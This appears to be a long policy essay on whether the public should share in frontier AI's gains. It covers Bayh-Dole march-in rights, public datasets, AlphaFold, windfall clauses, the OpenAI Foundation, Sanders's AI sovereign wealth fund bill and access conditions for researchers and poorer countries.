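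Taxpayers have grounds to complain of paying twice when they bore the cost and risk of the research. Investors bore most of both for frontier AI, so the public's claim is weaker. (OpenAI's early donors are an exception, and charity law governs their gifts.) The difference in funding also helps the public in one way. Conditions on federal grants can push companies towards inventions made without federal money. If a rule covered every frontier developer regardless of funding, investors could not switch to an exempt competitor, although they could still move their money abroad or into another industry.

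### What the public contributed to AI

AI companies also built on work that the public paid for or did itself. Patents give the most exact measure of the federally funded research. CSET found that federal money helped produce about 2 percent of the US patents granted between 1981 and 2020, and between 1.5 and 2.6 percent in any single year. The federally funded share of AI patents fell from 11 percent in 1989 to less than 3 percent in 2020, when the share in biotechnology was about 18 percent. One explanation CSET offers is that AI needed less government money once companies could profit from it.

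The 2 percent figure slightly overstates the Act's reach because it includes patents that federal agencies own. The AI figures understate what the field owes to public research because scientists published many of the important ideas without patenting them. Backpropagation, the method developers still use to train neural networks, became widely known through a 1986 article in *Nature* that lists the US Office of Naval Research as a funder. Anyone could use the method, so patent counts miss it, and nobody has a good way to put a price on it.

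The contribution of public datasets is easier to trace. The Protein Data Bank is a free archive, started in 1971, of protein shapes that scientists have worked out by experiment. Its US data centre, RCSB PDB, estimates in *Economic Analysis* that replacing the archive would cost about $100,000 per structure, which comes to about $21 billion for the 214,000 structures it held in 2023. Federal agencies budgeted only about $7.5 million that year for the centre to check, store and distribute the data, according to Berman and Burley's *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*. The review *The economic impact of open science* reports an estimate that the archive saves researchers time worth $2.5 billion a year.

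The largest of these figures is about 2,800 times the smallest, and each is a reasonable answer to a different question. None of them isolates the archive's value to AI. Berman and Burley report that the archive also helped in the discovery of all 34 small-molecule cancer drugs that US regulators approved from 2019 to 2023.

The text that people wrote is probably the largest contribution to language models, and the hardest to trace to anyone. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. That is about a fifth of a cent per word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words. For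 every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run, and for GPT-4 about 300 times as much.

The wage and speed are deliberately low. At this rate the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have cost $85,560 to write, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, not counting printing. But the estimate may be too high as a measure of what companies owe. Most people wrote for other reasons and still have their text, and a company that had to pay for every word would have used far fewer.

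Even if the total were large, most individuals would receive little. Someone who had posted 100,000 words online would get a single payment of about $214. Companies would also struggle to find that person because, as Kandpal and Raffel point out, most web pages don't identify their authors in a form that software can read.

Books are easier, because they have named authors and registered copyrights. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Kandpal and Raffel's method would value a novel at $150. But the settlement was about how Anthropic obtained the books. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought copies was fair use, which needs no permission.

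Under the Bayh-Dole Act, an agency can usually connect an invention to a grant number, but only some of the datasets used for AI have a comparable record. The missing records are a reason to collect from companies in general and spend the money on the public as a whole, rather than repay contributors one by one.

### Patents and secrets

The Act applies only to inventions that patent law or plant variety law could protect. Authors Alliance's *Why Bayh-Dole has nothing to do with public access to articles* (2025) explains that copyrightable work made under a grant falls under a separate regulation, which lets the agency copy and publish it for federal purposes and authorise others to do so. That regulation contains no march-in rights. UW–Madison's *Bayh-Dole Act* tells researchers that software may be patentable, copyrightable or both, and that the Act doesn't cover the copyright part. So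 even if a university trained a model entirely with federal money, march-in rights might not apply to its weights.

No single legal right covers an AI system, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Copyright can protect code that people wrote, and patents can protect some methods. Companies treat the weights, the training data and the instructions they give a model as trade secrets. It is unsettled whether copyright also covers weights, because a computer produces these numbers during training. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) argues that patent law is "ill-suited" to learning processes that are opaque and build on one another.

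Secrecy suits companies that sell access to a model without handing it over. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes in its guidance *Developing and protecting AI systems* that secrecy can be particularly effective when outsiders see only a system's output. Most developers also set terms of use, which typically forbid customers to build competing models. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) found that no developer had yet sued for damages or an injunction under such terms, and doubted that courts would enforce them.

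Secrecy usually harms university researchers more than a patent does, but it may be better for a rival company, because a patent owner can stop someone who made the same discovery independently and the owner of a secret can't. An AI company therefore keeps its exclusivity only while it stays ahead, and a competitor with enough money and computing power can end it without anyone's permission.

A competitor that gets a compulsory licence on a patented drug through march-in may still be years from selling it. With a secret model, the government would have to make the company hand over the weights, and whoever received them could run the model almost at once, given enough computers. This would be a much stronger remedy than march-in, but the government could not undo it if the weights leaked.

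### Does AI development need exclusivity?

Exclusive rights help most when a product costs a lot to develop and little to copy. Frontier models seem to fit this description. Kandpal and Raffel cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model doubles every nine months, and copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

However, an AI company gets its exclusivity by keeping the weights to itself, so it does not need a licence from a university or a grant of rights from the government. The billions of dollars now going into AI show that this protection is enough to attract investors, but not whether they would accept less, because nobody has offered them less. There is a little evidence that some developers would accept less. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model for anyone to use, although it may have had reasons other than sales,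 such as building a reputation.

How long the exclusivity lasts may matter more than whether it exists. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month after running costs for ten months, until a better model replaces it. The company earns $2 billion, for a profit of $1 billion. If it had to publish the weights on the first day, and competition cut its earnings to $50 million a month, it would earn $500 million and lose half its investment. If it had to publish them after a year, its profit on this model would be unchanged, because customers would already have stopped using it.

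The figures are hypothetical, and the example leaves out how old weights might help a rival build its next model. But it shows why the case for a 20-year patent on a medicine doesn't apply to a product that is out of date within a year or two.

Frontier models also avoid the main problem Congress wanted to solve in 1980, that inventions were going unused. AI companies usually sell a new model as soon as they release it, and for thousands of purposes, so they have little reason to leave it idle. Selling access to all paying customers is more like the non-exclusive licensing of the Cohen-Boyer method than an exclusive licence. But a Cohen-Boyer licensee could splice DNA in its own laboratory, while an AI customer depends on the company to keep the model running and the terms unchanged.

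Safety is a reason for exclusivity that rarely applies to university inventions. If a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, publishing its weights permanently removes any control over who gets that help. The nearest equivalent in patent law is a secrecy order, which stops an inventor from publishing something that could harm national security. About 5,800 patents were under such orders in 2017, according to CSET. The government decides what a secrecy order covers, whereas an AI company decides for itself what to keep secret and also profits from the secrecy, so outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or profit weighed more.

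### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It links publicly funded science to commercial AI because DeepMind trained it on protein structures from the Protein Data Bank. Taxpayers funded those structures, according to *The Invisible Infrastructure* (2026), a Clinical Research News account of a panel at the Bio-IT World conference.

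The archive became so complete because scientists made sharing compulsory. Depositing a structure was voluntary at first. In the 1980s researchers petitioned to make it a condition of publication, and after an international committee issued guidelines in 1989, most journals adopted the rule. The archive places no restrictions on use, and Google DeepMind's documentation for *AlphaFold 3*, the latest public version, lists it as free for commercial purposes. So nobody who paid for a structure can claim a share of what DeepMind earns from it.

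DeepMind at first shared AlphaFold 2 generously with the public. In 2020 the system won an international contest for predicting protein structures, and DeepMind published the method and code the following year. It also put predicted structures online for free, initially for about 300,000 proteins and later for more than 214 million, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

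AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in May 2024, can also predict how a protein binds to other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Google's parent, Alphabet, set up in 2021. At first, other scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work and with a fixed list of molecules. They could not see the code. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* describes their complaints that they couldn't test their own compounds, while Isomorphic was already using the model on projects with drug companies. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, told *Nature* at the time that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's commercial work.

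Six months later DeepMind released the code and weights to academics. Companies may now use the code, but Google provides the weights only for non-commercial purposes and at its "sole discretion". Without the weights, a company would have to train the model again at its own expense.

Isomorphic Labs has kept its next system, IsoDDE, entirely to itself. In February 2026 the company reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins bind to small molecules. It published a 27-page report on the results but disclosed little about how it had achieved them. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called the system a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details", according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive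 new AI*.

AlphaFold 3 did not stay ahead for long. By 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had released Boltz-2, an open model that comes close to its performance and can also estimate how strongly a drug binds. They could do this because the public archive was as open to them as to DeepMind. A patent on AlphaFold's method might have stopped them. So far, open public data has limited DeepMind's exclusivity, and there is no claim on the company that could have done so.

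This protection could weaken if private data becomes more important. Isomorphic combines public data with synthetic data and data it hopes to license, and it has tried to get access to drug companies' unpublished structures. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential to IsoDDE's results, because his own team is still improving its models with public data. If he is wrong, academics may not catch up next time.

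Isomorphic is well funded. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 17 November 2026 that it had raised $5 billion, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026). The previous month, it was reportedly raising funding at a valuation of up to $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026). None of Isomorphic's own medicines had yet entered clinical trials, so investors were paying mainly for the system and the people who run it.

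The usual argument for exclusivity applies more to those medicines than to the system that designs them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect AI to make hypotheses almost free to generate, while physical testing stays slow and expensive. They cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market. Isomorphic can protect that spending without keeping the prediction system secret, by patenting each drug as insulin makers did when they used the Cohen-Boyer method. But if rivals had the same system, they might find and patent the same molecules first, so secrecy still has commercial value.

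The UK Sovereign AI Fund invested in Isomorphic's latest round, so British taxpayers may gain from their government's shares if the company succeeds. The American taxpayers who helped pay for the archive have no such stake, although they may benefit from new medicines and from tax on the profits.

### Which evidence carries over

The table rates how well the evidence on university patents carries over to frontier AI, for each of the five measures of public benefit.

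| Measure | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether inventions come into use | Poorly | Companies sell frontier models from the start, so few lie idle. The evidence still applies to products that need long development, such as medicines designed with AI. |
| Whether others can build on the result | Well | Celera restricted its gene data by contract, much as AI companies restrict their models. Safety is an additional reason for limits on AI. |
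| Whether people can obtain and afford it | Partly | Several companies sell similar models, which limits what each can charge. A patented medicine designed with AI could still cost as much as Xtandi, and march-in rights would not apply without federal funding. |
| Who receives the income | Partly | Investors' need to cover failures matters in both cases. Public contributions to AI are much harder to trace, and no grant agreement supports a claim. |
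| Who controls decisions | Partly | Agencies' failure to use march-in is a warning about any power that officials may choose not to use. Decisions about AI also involve safety, and nobody can recall published weights. |

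## Would a public share of AI profits or stock work?

No grant agreement gives the public a share of what frontier AI earns, so a share would have to come from a company's promise, a gift of stock, an act of Congress or a deal with the government. People have proposed all of these, and a charity already holds a large stake in OpenAI.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies make this promise in a binding contract while huge profits are still unlikely. The share owed would depend on a company's annual pre-tax profit as a percentage of the world's economic output, so the profit thresholds would rise as the world economy grew.

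Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The table applies it to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share given away | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
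| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | None |

The company would give away about $488 billion, just under 10 percent of its profit.

The schedule would bring in very little at today's profits. In 2024, when world output was about $111 trillion, Alphabet earned about $120 billion before tax and would have owed less than $100 million. A company that earned $500 billion, more than any company has earned in a year, would have owed about $3.9 billion, or less than 1 percent of its profit.

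O'Keefe and colleagues set the thresholds high to keep the expected cost of signing low. For a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, they put the present cost of the promise at about $650 million, discounting future payments by 10 percent a year. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $410 million, so the promise is expensive but not absurd.

By the same method, if the company waited until it had a 20 percent chance of reaching that profit within ten years, the promise would cost about $340 billion, more than 500 times as much. Directors could probably defend the smaller sum to shareholders as good for the company's reputation, but not the larger one. No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause so far.

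The money would go to a separate body, the "distributor". O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would run it, but suggest elected managers, a role for international organisations or a right for individuals to sue. The distributor could spend the money worldwide, whereas a national tax mostly helps the country that collects it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the company some influence over the spending to make it more willing to sign. The essay *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the companies' managers would benefit most from a windfall clause and that the clause would concentrate power further.

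The university evidence supports the high thresholds. Like the top tier of Woodson's plan, a charge that applies only to enormous profits should discourage few ordinary projects.

### Loopholes and missing profits

A company that owed $488 billion would try hard to avoid paying, and O'Keefe and colleagues address the most obvious ways it might do so. The contract could count every subsidiary's profits, wherever earned, so moving profits to a low-tax country would not reduce what the company owed. The company could not lawfully pay everything to its shareholders first, because its obligation under the clause would count as a debt. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed the clause, the sale price would count as profit.

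This last answer depends on the buyer paying the technology's full value. Suppose the company sells it for $1 trillion early on, when nobody knows what it will be worth. In the 2060 example, the company would owe only 1 percent of $732 billion, or about $7 billion. The buyer could then earn $5 trillion a year and owe nothing.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, adds that a court would not normally undo such a sale if the buyer had acted in good faith. The distributor could claim damages, but a judge who considered the windfall "remote speculation" might award very little, so breaking the promise could be cheaper than keeping it. The analysis recommends considering a promise of shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to enforce a promise of something the other side can't buy elsewhere.

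The AI safety researcher Jan Leike pointed out another imbalance in a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*. A company with $11 trillion in annual profit could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause, while the people drafting it might have $10 million. Under the illustrative schedule, the company would owe only about $1.7 trillion, which limits what it could rationally spend, but that is still 170,000 times the drafting budget. Leike doubted that courts had ever heard a case with a ratio much above 1,000 to 1. One reader replied that extra lawyers must add less and less after a certain point, but nobody knows whether a contract would survive that much legal spending.

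University contracts involve far less money and still have gaps, as Texas A&M's licence to TexasLDPC showed.

A company may also never declare a profit. It can spend all its income on the next model for years, and its owners can still become rich as the stock rises. *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026) reported in June 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable. A clause based on market value would avoid this problem, but the company might not have the cash to pay.

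OpenAI's profit caps were the closest a leading AI company has come to a windfall clause. OpenAI removed them in 2025, before they had produced any payments. It could do so because the nonprofit entitled to profits above the caps agreed to take stock instead. A windfall clause would therefore need a recipient that is independent of the company and willing to refuse such an exchange.

### Charities and founders that hold stock

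The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that made that exchange, became the largest US charity by assets. At the end of 2025 it held $167 billion in OpenAI stock (about $140.2 billion) and rights to more shares (about $26.8 billion), according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or about 0.02 percent of its assets.

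That percentage is misleading because the Foundation received its stake only in late October 2025 and had started the year with about $14 million. Its 2026 record is a better guide. In the eight months to early December, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out hundreds of millions of that, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

A full year at that rate would come to $1.5 billion, or about 0.9 percent of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. US law generally requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which for an organisation this size would be more than $8 billion. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is not legally a private foundation.

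If the Foundation wants to spend much more, it will probably have to sell stock, since OpenAI has no profits to distribute. If the Foundation sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, its stake would fall from about 22.5 percent to about 11 percent after 14 years, even if OpenAI issued no new stock, and its control of the board would weaken.

The OpenAI Foundation's board decides where the money goes, and the public has no vote on its choices. The Foundation's website lists its initial priorities as curing diseases, making society more resilient to AI's risks, and supporting civil society.

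In 1993 the health insurer Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and argued that it owed charity nothing because it was still a nonprofit itself. State regulators disagreed, and in 1996 two new health foundations received cash and WellPoint stock. One of them, the California HealthCare Foundation, was to sell the stock and pass 80 percent of the proceeds to the other, the California Endowment. Both still fund health projects in the state.

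The California foundations gave up any lasting hold on the insurer in exchange for money they could spend. This made sense because the insurer was an established business whose value was fairly easy to estimate. The OpenAI Foundation has kept its hold on the company and has little cash. Its caution about selling is understandable, since Stanford sold its Google shares early and missed most of the gain. But nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in one company, which most endowments would consider reckless.

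Anthropic's stock could also produce very large gifts. Fortune reported in October 2026, when the company filed to go public, that its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The Associated Press (2026) put the company's valuation at $965 billion in June. If the founders together owned 10 percent, the pledges would be worth about $77 billion.

But a pledge by an individual is usually much weaker than a contract. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast the Giving Pledge, a non-binding promise that many billionaires have signed, with the Founders Pledge, which legally commits entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their companies. Each Anthropic founder can also choose which causes to fund, and the founders can give away the stock without losing their majority vote on most company matters.

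### Half of every large AI company

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would take a share of AI companies for the public rather than rely on voluntary gifts. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on their stock, paid in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would give the Treasury another 100 million, which would halve everyone else's percentage. The bill does not exempt charities, so the OpenAI Foundation's holding would fall from about 22.5 percent to about 11 percent.

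The tax would apply once a company's annual sales from AI passed $200 million, whether or not it made a profit. The bill counts data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robots and models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. Companies with other businesses would have to separate the AI part within 90 days. A start-up whose sales rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its stock. Woodson's plan also has a cliff, but a company that crosses it would risk only part of a year's profit.

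Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, minus the fund's running costs, on direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion, the Associated Press reported. Five percent of that is about $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American.

Where this cash would come from is unclear. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. Since the public would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends to all shareholders. All the companies in the S&P 500 stock index together paid about $630 billion in 2024. When reporters asked what would happen if AI companies remained unprofitable, Sanders replied, "We will see what happens," according to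 Munis.

#### The legal and economic objections

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property", according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). The Constitution bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation, and O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that companies could use this rule to challenge a government acquisition of shares.

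The bill describes the transfer as an excise tax on AI activity, and courts rarely treat taxes as takings. Companies would probably reply that the charge depends on what a company is worth, not on what it does. If a court agreed that this made it a tax on property, Congress might have to divide the burden among the states by population, which would be impractical. No court has ruled on a tax quite like this one, so either side could win.

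The economic objections are stronger. In the earlier example, a $50 million medicine had a 10 percent chance of bringing in $800 million. If the public took half the company after a success, investors would get $400 million, or $40 million on average counting failures, so they would not spend the $50 million. The tax would not undo investments companies have already made, but it would also apply to every new company that reached the threshold.

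The rule on later share issues might do even more damage. Whenever a company issued new stock, including stock for its employees, it would have to give the fund the same number of shares for free. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from investors and is then worth $110 billion. The fund's half rises from $50 billion to $55 billion, and the new investors hold stock worth the $10 billion they paid. The earlier private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. They gain only if the company turns the $10 billion into more than $20 billion of extra value. That is a serious obstacle for frontier developers, which have to raise money often.

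The Center Square, a news service, quotes analysts who expect companies to move abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by treating some foreign companies as American for tax purposes, such as one that takes over a US AI company but is still mostly owned by that company's old shareholders. This would not stop founders from starting their next company in another country. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which considers taxes on AI companies' excess profits, also warns that without agreement between countries, companies may change where they train and run their models.

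The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that giving the government seats on company boards would slow innovation. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and elect as many directors as the shares allowed. These directors could put aims such as worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. The president would choose commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, could remove them only for misconduct or neglect, and could appoint no more than four from one party.

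These protections are better than those in the march-in rules. But half the votes in every large AI company would be a much more powerful tool than march-in, and the Commerce Department's threat to Harvard's patents shows that officials may use such a tool in an unrelated dispute. The commission would at least have to publish its votes every quarter.

#### How large does a public share need to be?

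A smaller share might achieve most of what Sanders wants. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) models how productive AI would have to become before the public's share of AI income could pay for transfers worth 11 percent of US economic output, about the cost of a large basic income.

If the public receives about 15 percent of AI income, AI would have to make the tasks it automates five to seven times as productive as they are today. At 33 percent, the figure falls to about 3.2 times, and Nayebi's formula gives about 1.5 times if the public takes everything. Raising the public's share from 15 to 33 percent therefore lowers the requirement more than raising it from 33 to 100 percent. The model assumes that people invest the same proportion of output however much the public takes. In practice a larger public share would deter more investment, so the model probably makes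 high shares look better than they are.

### A negotiated public wealth fund

AI companies have proposed smaller public stakes. In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, which would hold shares or other assets and use the returns for citizens. According to the news summary *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four day work week*, the fund would be nationally managed, get part of its starting money from AI companies, and invest in both AI firms and other businesses. Sam Altman called the paper a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on relevant companies could finance a basic income.

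Altman met Sanders in June and told him he supported public ownership of some AI stock but could not accept 50 percent. Sanders told the Associated Press that people like Altman and Trump might offer "5% of our profits" to buy off the public.

A 5 percent stake would produce modest payments. If half the companies' stock is worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates, a 5 percent stake is worth $700 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would come to $35 billion, or about $100 per person. A fund that also invested in other businesses would earn dividends from the beginning, so it could pay people before the AI companies made any profit.

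President Trump has also shown interest in a public stake, saying that "it almost becomes a partnership with the American public". As of June 2026 the White House had not said how much stock it wanted or how it would use it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favoured a sovereign wealth fund, owned by the national government, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the stock into "Trump Accounts", the new federal investment accounts for children.

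The administration had already negotiated one such stake in August 2025, when the government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of that money was grants that Intel had been awarded but not yet received. The government took no seat on Intel's board.

Intel agreed because it wanted the money, as New York University did in its deal with the city. Frontier AI companies can raise money elsewhere, but they need permits for data centres and power lines, and many want government contracts. The government could ask for stock in return, but companies might then expect lighter regulation. A government that owns AI stock also loses money when it blocks a dangerous but profitable product.

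Politicians would decide how to spend the income. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 but only $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill. The fund grew over that period, but the state legislature sets the payment each year and also uses the fund's earnings for the state budget. A national AI fund would face the same pressure to help cover the government's budget.

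### Few winners, early claims

The university record suggests two tests for these proposals. The first is whether the public would have a claim on whichever companies end up winning, since income from innovation comes from a few big successes. The second is whether that claim would be in place before they succeed, since claims are hard to add afterward, as the long campaign over Xtandi's price showed.

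| Proposal | Does the public share in the winners? | Is the claim in place before success? |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Only if the winners have signed | Yes, if they sign while a windfall is unlikely |
| OpenAI Foundation | Only if OpenAI is one of them | Yes, but the earlier claim on very large profits is gone |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Only if Anthropic is one of them | Yes, but the public probably can't enforce it |
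| Sanders bill | Yes, if they come under US law | No |
| Negotiated wealth fund | Only if the winners contribute | Partly, because companies are already worth a great deal |

The Foundation's percentage is much larger than anything the companies are likely to offer a national fund, but the public might still be better off with small stakes in every company. Suppose there are ten AI developers, one of them will be worth $5 trillion, and the others will fail. A 26 percent stake in one developer, chosen at random, would be worth $1.3 trillion if that developer succeeded and nothing if it failed, or $130 billion on average. A 5 percent stake in all ten would be worth $250 billion whichever one succeeded.

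Congress can sometimes claim a share of an industry's gains after they appear. In 1980, the year it passed the Bayh-Dole Act, it created a "windfall profit" tax on American crude oil because prices had jumped. The government expected to collect about $390 billion but, mainly because oil prices fell, had received only about $80 billion when Congress repealed the tax in 1988. Unlike an oil company, which could not move its wells to another country, an AI company can train its next model abroad.

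Alaska acted earlier, creating its Permanent Fund in 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the pipeline from the state's largest field. Voters approved a constitutional amendment requiring that at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties go into the fund. The state owned the land and the companies knew the terms, so the royalty would have been hard to call confiscation.

It is too late for that kind of bargain with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose investors paid prices that assumed they would keep their shares, but it is still possible with companies that are small or not yet founded. If every new developer that used federal computing power or research money had to give a public fund the right to, say, 5 percent of its stock, investors could account for that in the price they paid. Developers that needed nothing from the government could still refuse, so getting a share of every company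 would require a law that applies to all of them.

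## Can conditions on access and control secure the public's benefit?

People can benefit from a technology without owning any part of the company that sells it. Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company patented it but let every other carmaker use it free. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s but kept them secret for more than three generations. Other doctors had nothing like them until a Flemish surgeon published a similar design.

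*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares these two inventions to argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including AI, and that being free to buy it is not enough. One of the paper's five arguments is that inventors draw on knowledge that people around the world built up together.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights is narrower. It is strongest when a technology is the only or best way to meet a basic need, which they accept is mostly not yet true of AI. It also weakens once people's needs are met, so it supports reaching the poorest people first more than it supports cheaper subscriptions in rich countries. They suggest several ways to provide access, including open release, free services and provision by governments, but do not work out how to pay for them while keeping companies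 innovating.

### Who would pay for access

The cost of giving people free access to a model depends largely on whether they would otherwise have paid. Suppose a company offers a free service to 50 million people in a poor country, and the computing costs 50 cents a month per person, or $300 million a year in total. If one person in a hundred would have paid $10 a month, the company also loses $60 million a year in sales. In a rich country with the same number of users, where one in five would have paid that price, it would lose $1.2 billion a year in sales. Bristol-Myers Squibb lost little when it agreed not to enforce the patent on its HIV drug Zerit in South Africa, because few people there would otherwise have bought it.

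AI companies already offer limited free versions and recover the cost from subscribers, advertisers and investors. But they decide how good the free version is and can withdraw it. To guarantee access, a government could buy it for its citizens at a fixed price, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost.

Access for researchers is much cheaper because there are few of them. Deciding what they may see is harder, since a scientist who can only send questions to a model can't examine how it produces the answers. The European Union's Digital Services Act sets out a procedure for a similar problem with large social media platforms and search engines. A national regulator vets researchers who want internal data to study risks to society, then asks the company to supply the data. The company has 15 days to object, and can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it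 would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

AI companies mostly decide such matters for themselves. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. The access is unusually deep, but Anthropic chose who received it.

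Other researchers want to build models of their own. Training one large language model can cost $300 million to $400 million, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). The paper recommends public computing centres that give priority to public-interest projects under published rules. The United States has run a pilot of this kind, the National AI Research Resource, since January 2024. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full version. If all of that money went to training runs at that price, it would pay for six to nine of them.

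Public computing can support many modest projects at taxpayers' expense and with little cost to AI companies, but it will not keep a public competitor at the frontier. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 stock market listing and a private sale alongside it.

Publishing a model's weights gives researchers the fullest access but ends the company's exclusivity. In the earlier example of a $1 billion model, that exclusivity was worth nothing once customers had moved on, so delayed release is probably the cheapest way for a company to open a model completely. Everyone else still bears a risk, because nobody can withdraw the weights if someone later finds a dangerous use for them. A funder could require a safety test before each release, but it would have to name someone to judge the result.

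### Access for poorer countries

A few rich countries hold most of the computing power that frontier AI needs. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points out that these countries get priority in using the chips and can tax them, while other countries have to rent them. It proposes taxing the use of AI instead, which could raise revenue in the countries where users live.

Development banks and donors could pay for computing time in poorer countries, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends. But the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by about 100 experts, found only limited evidence that such investment helps. It was unclear whether the equipment would build local expertise or sit idle for lack of skilled staff. Some countries would also need better electricity grids and internet networks, which would cost billions of dollars in a country like Nigeria.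 A subsidised service that people can use on a phone needs less local expertise, but two billion people have no internet connection.

If several governments trained a model together, they could share it in two ways, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international AI institutions. Users everywhere could connect to one central service, which lowers the risk of theft because the weights stay in one place. Or the partners could give the model to a licensed organisation in each country, which would adapt it and offer access locally. A country with its own copy would keep the service if the partners fell out, but each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

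The same proposal treats wider sharing as both a moral duty and a possible bargain. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on biological resources, countries that supply genetic material receive a share of the benefits. With AI, poorer countries could offer cooperation on safety, since misuse in those countries could also harm rich ones. Such a bargain gives both sides a reason to keep it.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes much further, proposing international coordination of computing power, data, algorithms and chips, partly modeled on the World Trade Organization. The countries that control the chips would have to agree, but they have the least to gain.

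### Terms that governments could write in at the start

A government can negotiate the strongest conditions before it provides its support. An agency that lends computing power could require the company to publish the resulting model after a year. An agency that supplies health records could require low prices for public hospitals on any product trained with them. A government that buys AI services could require the company to accept audits and to give a minimum period of notice before withdrawing a model.

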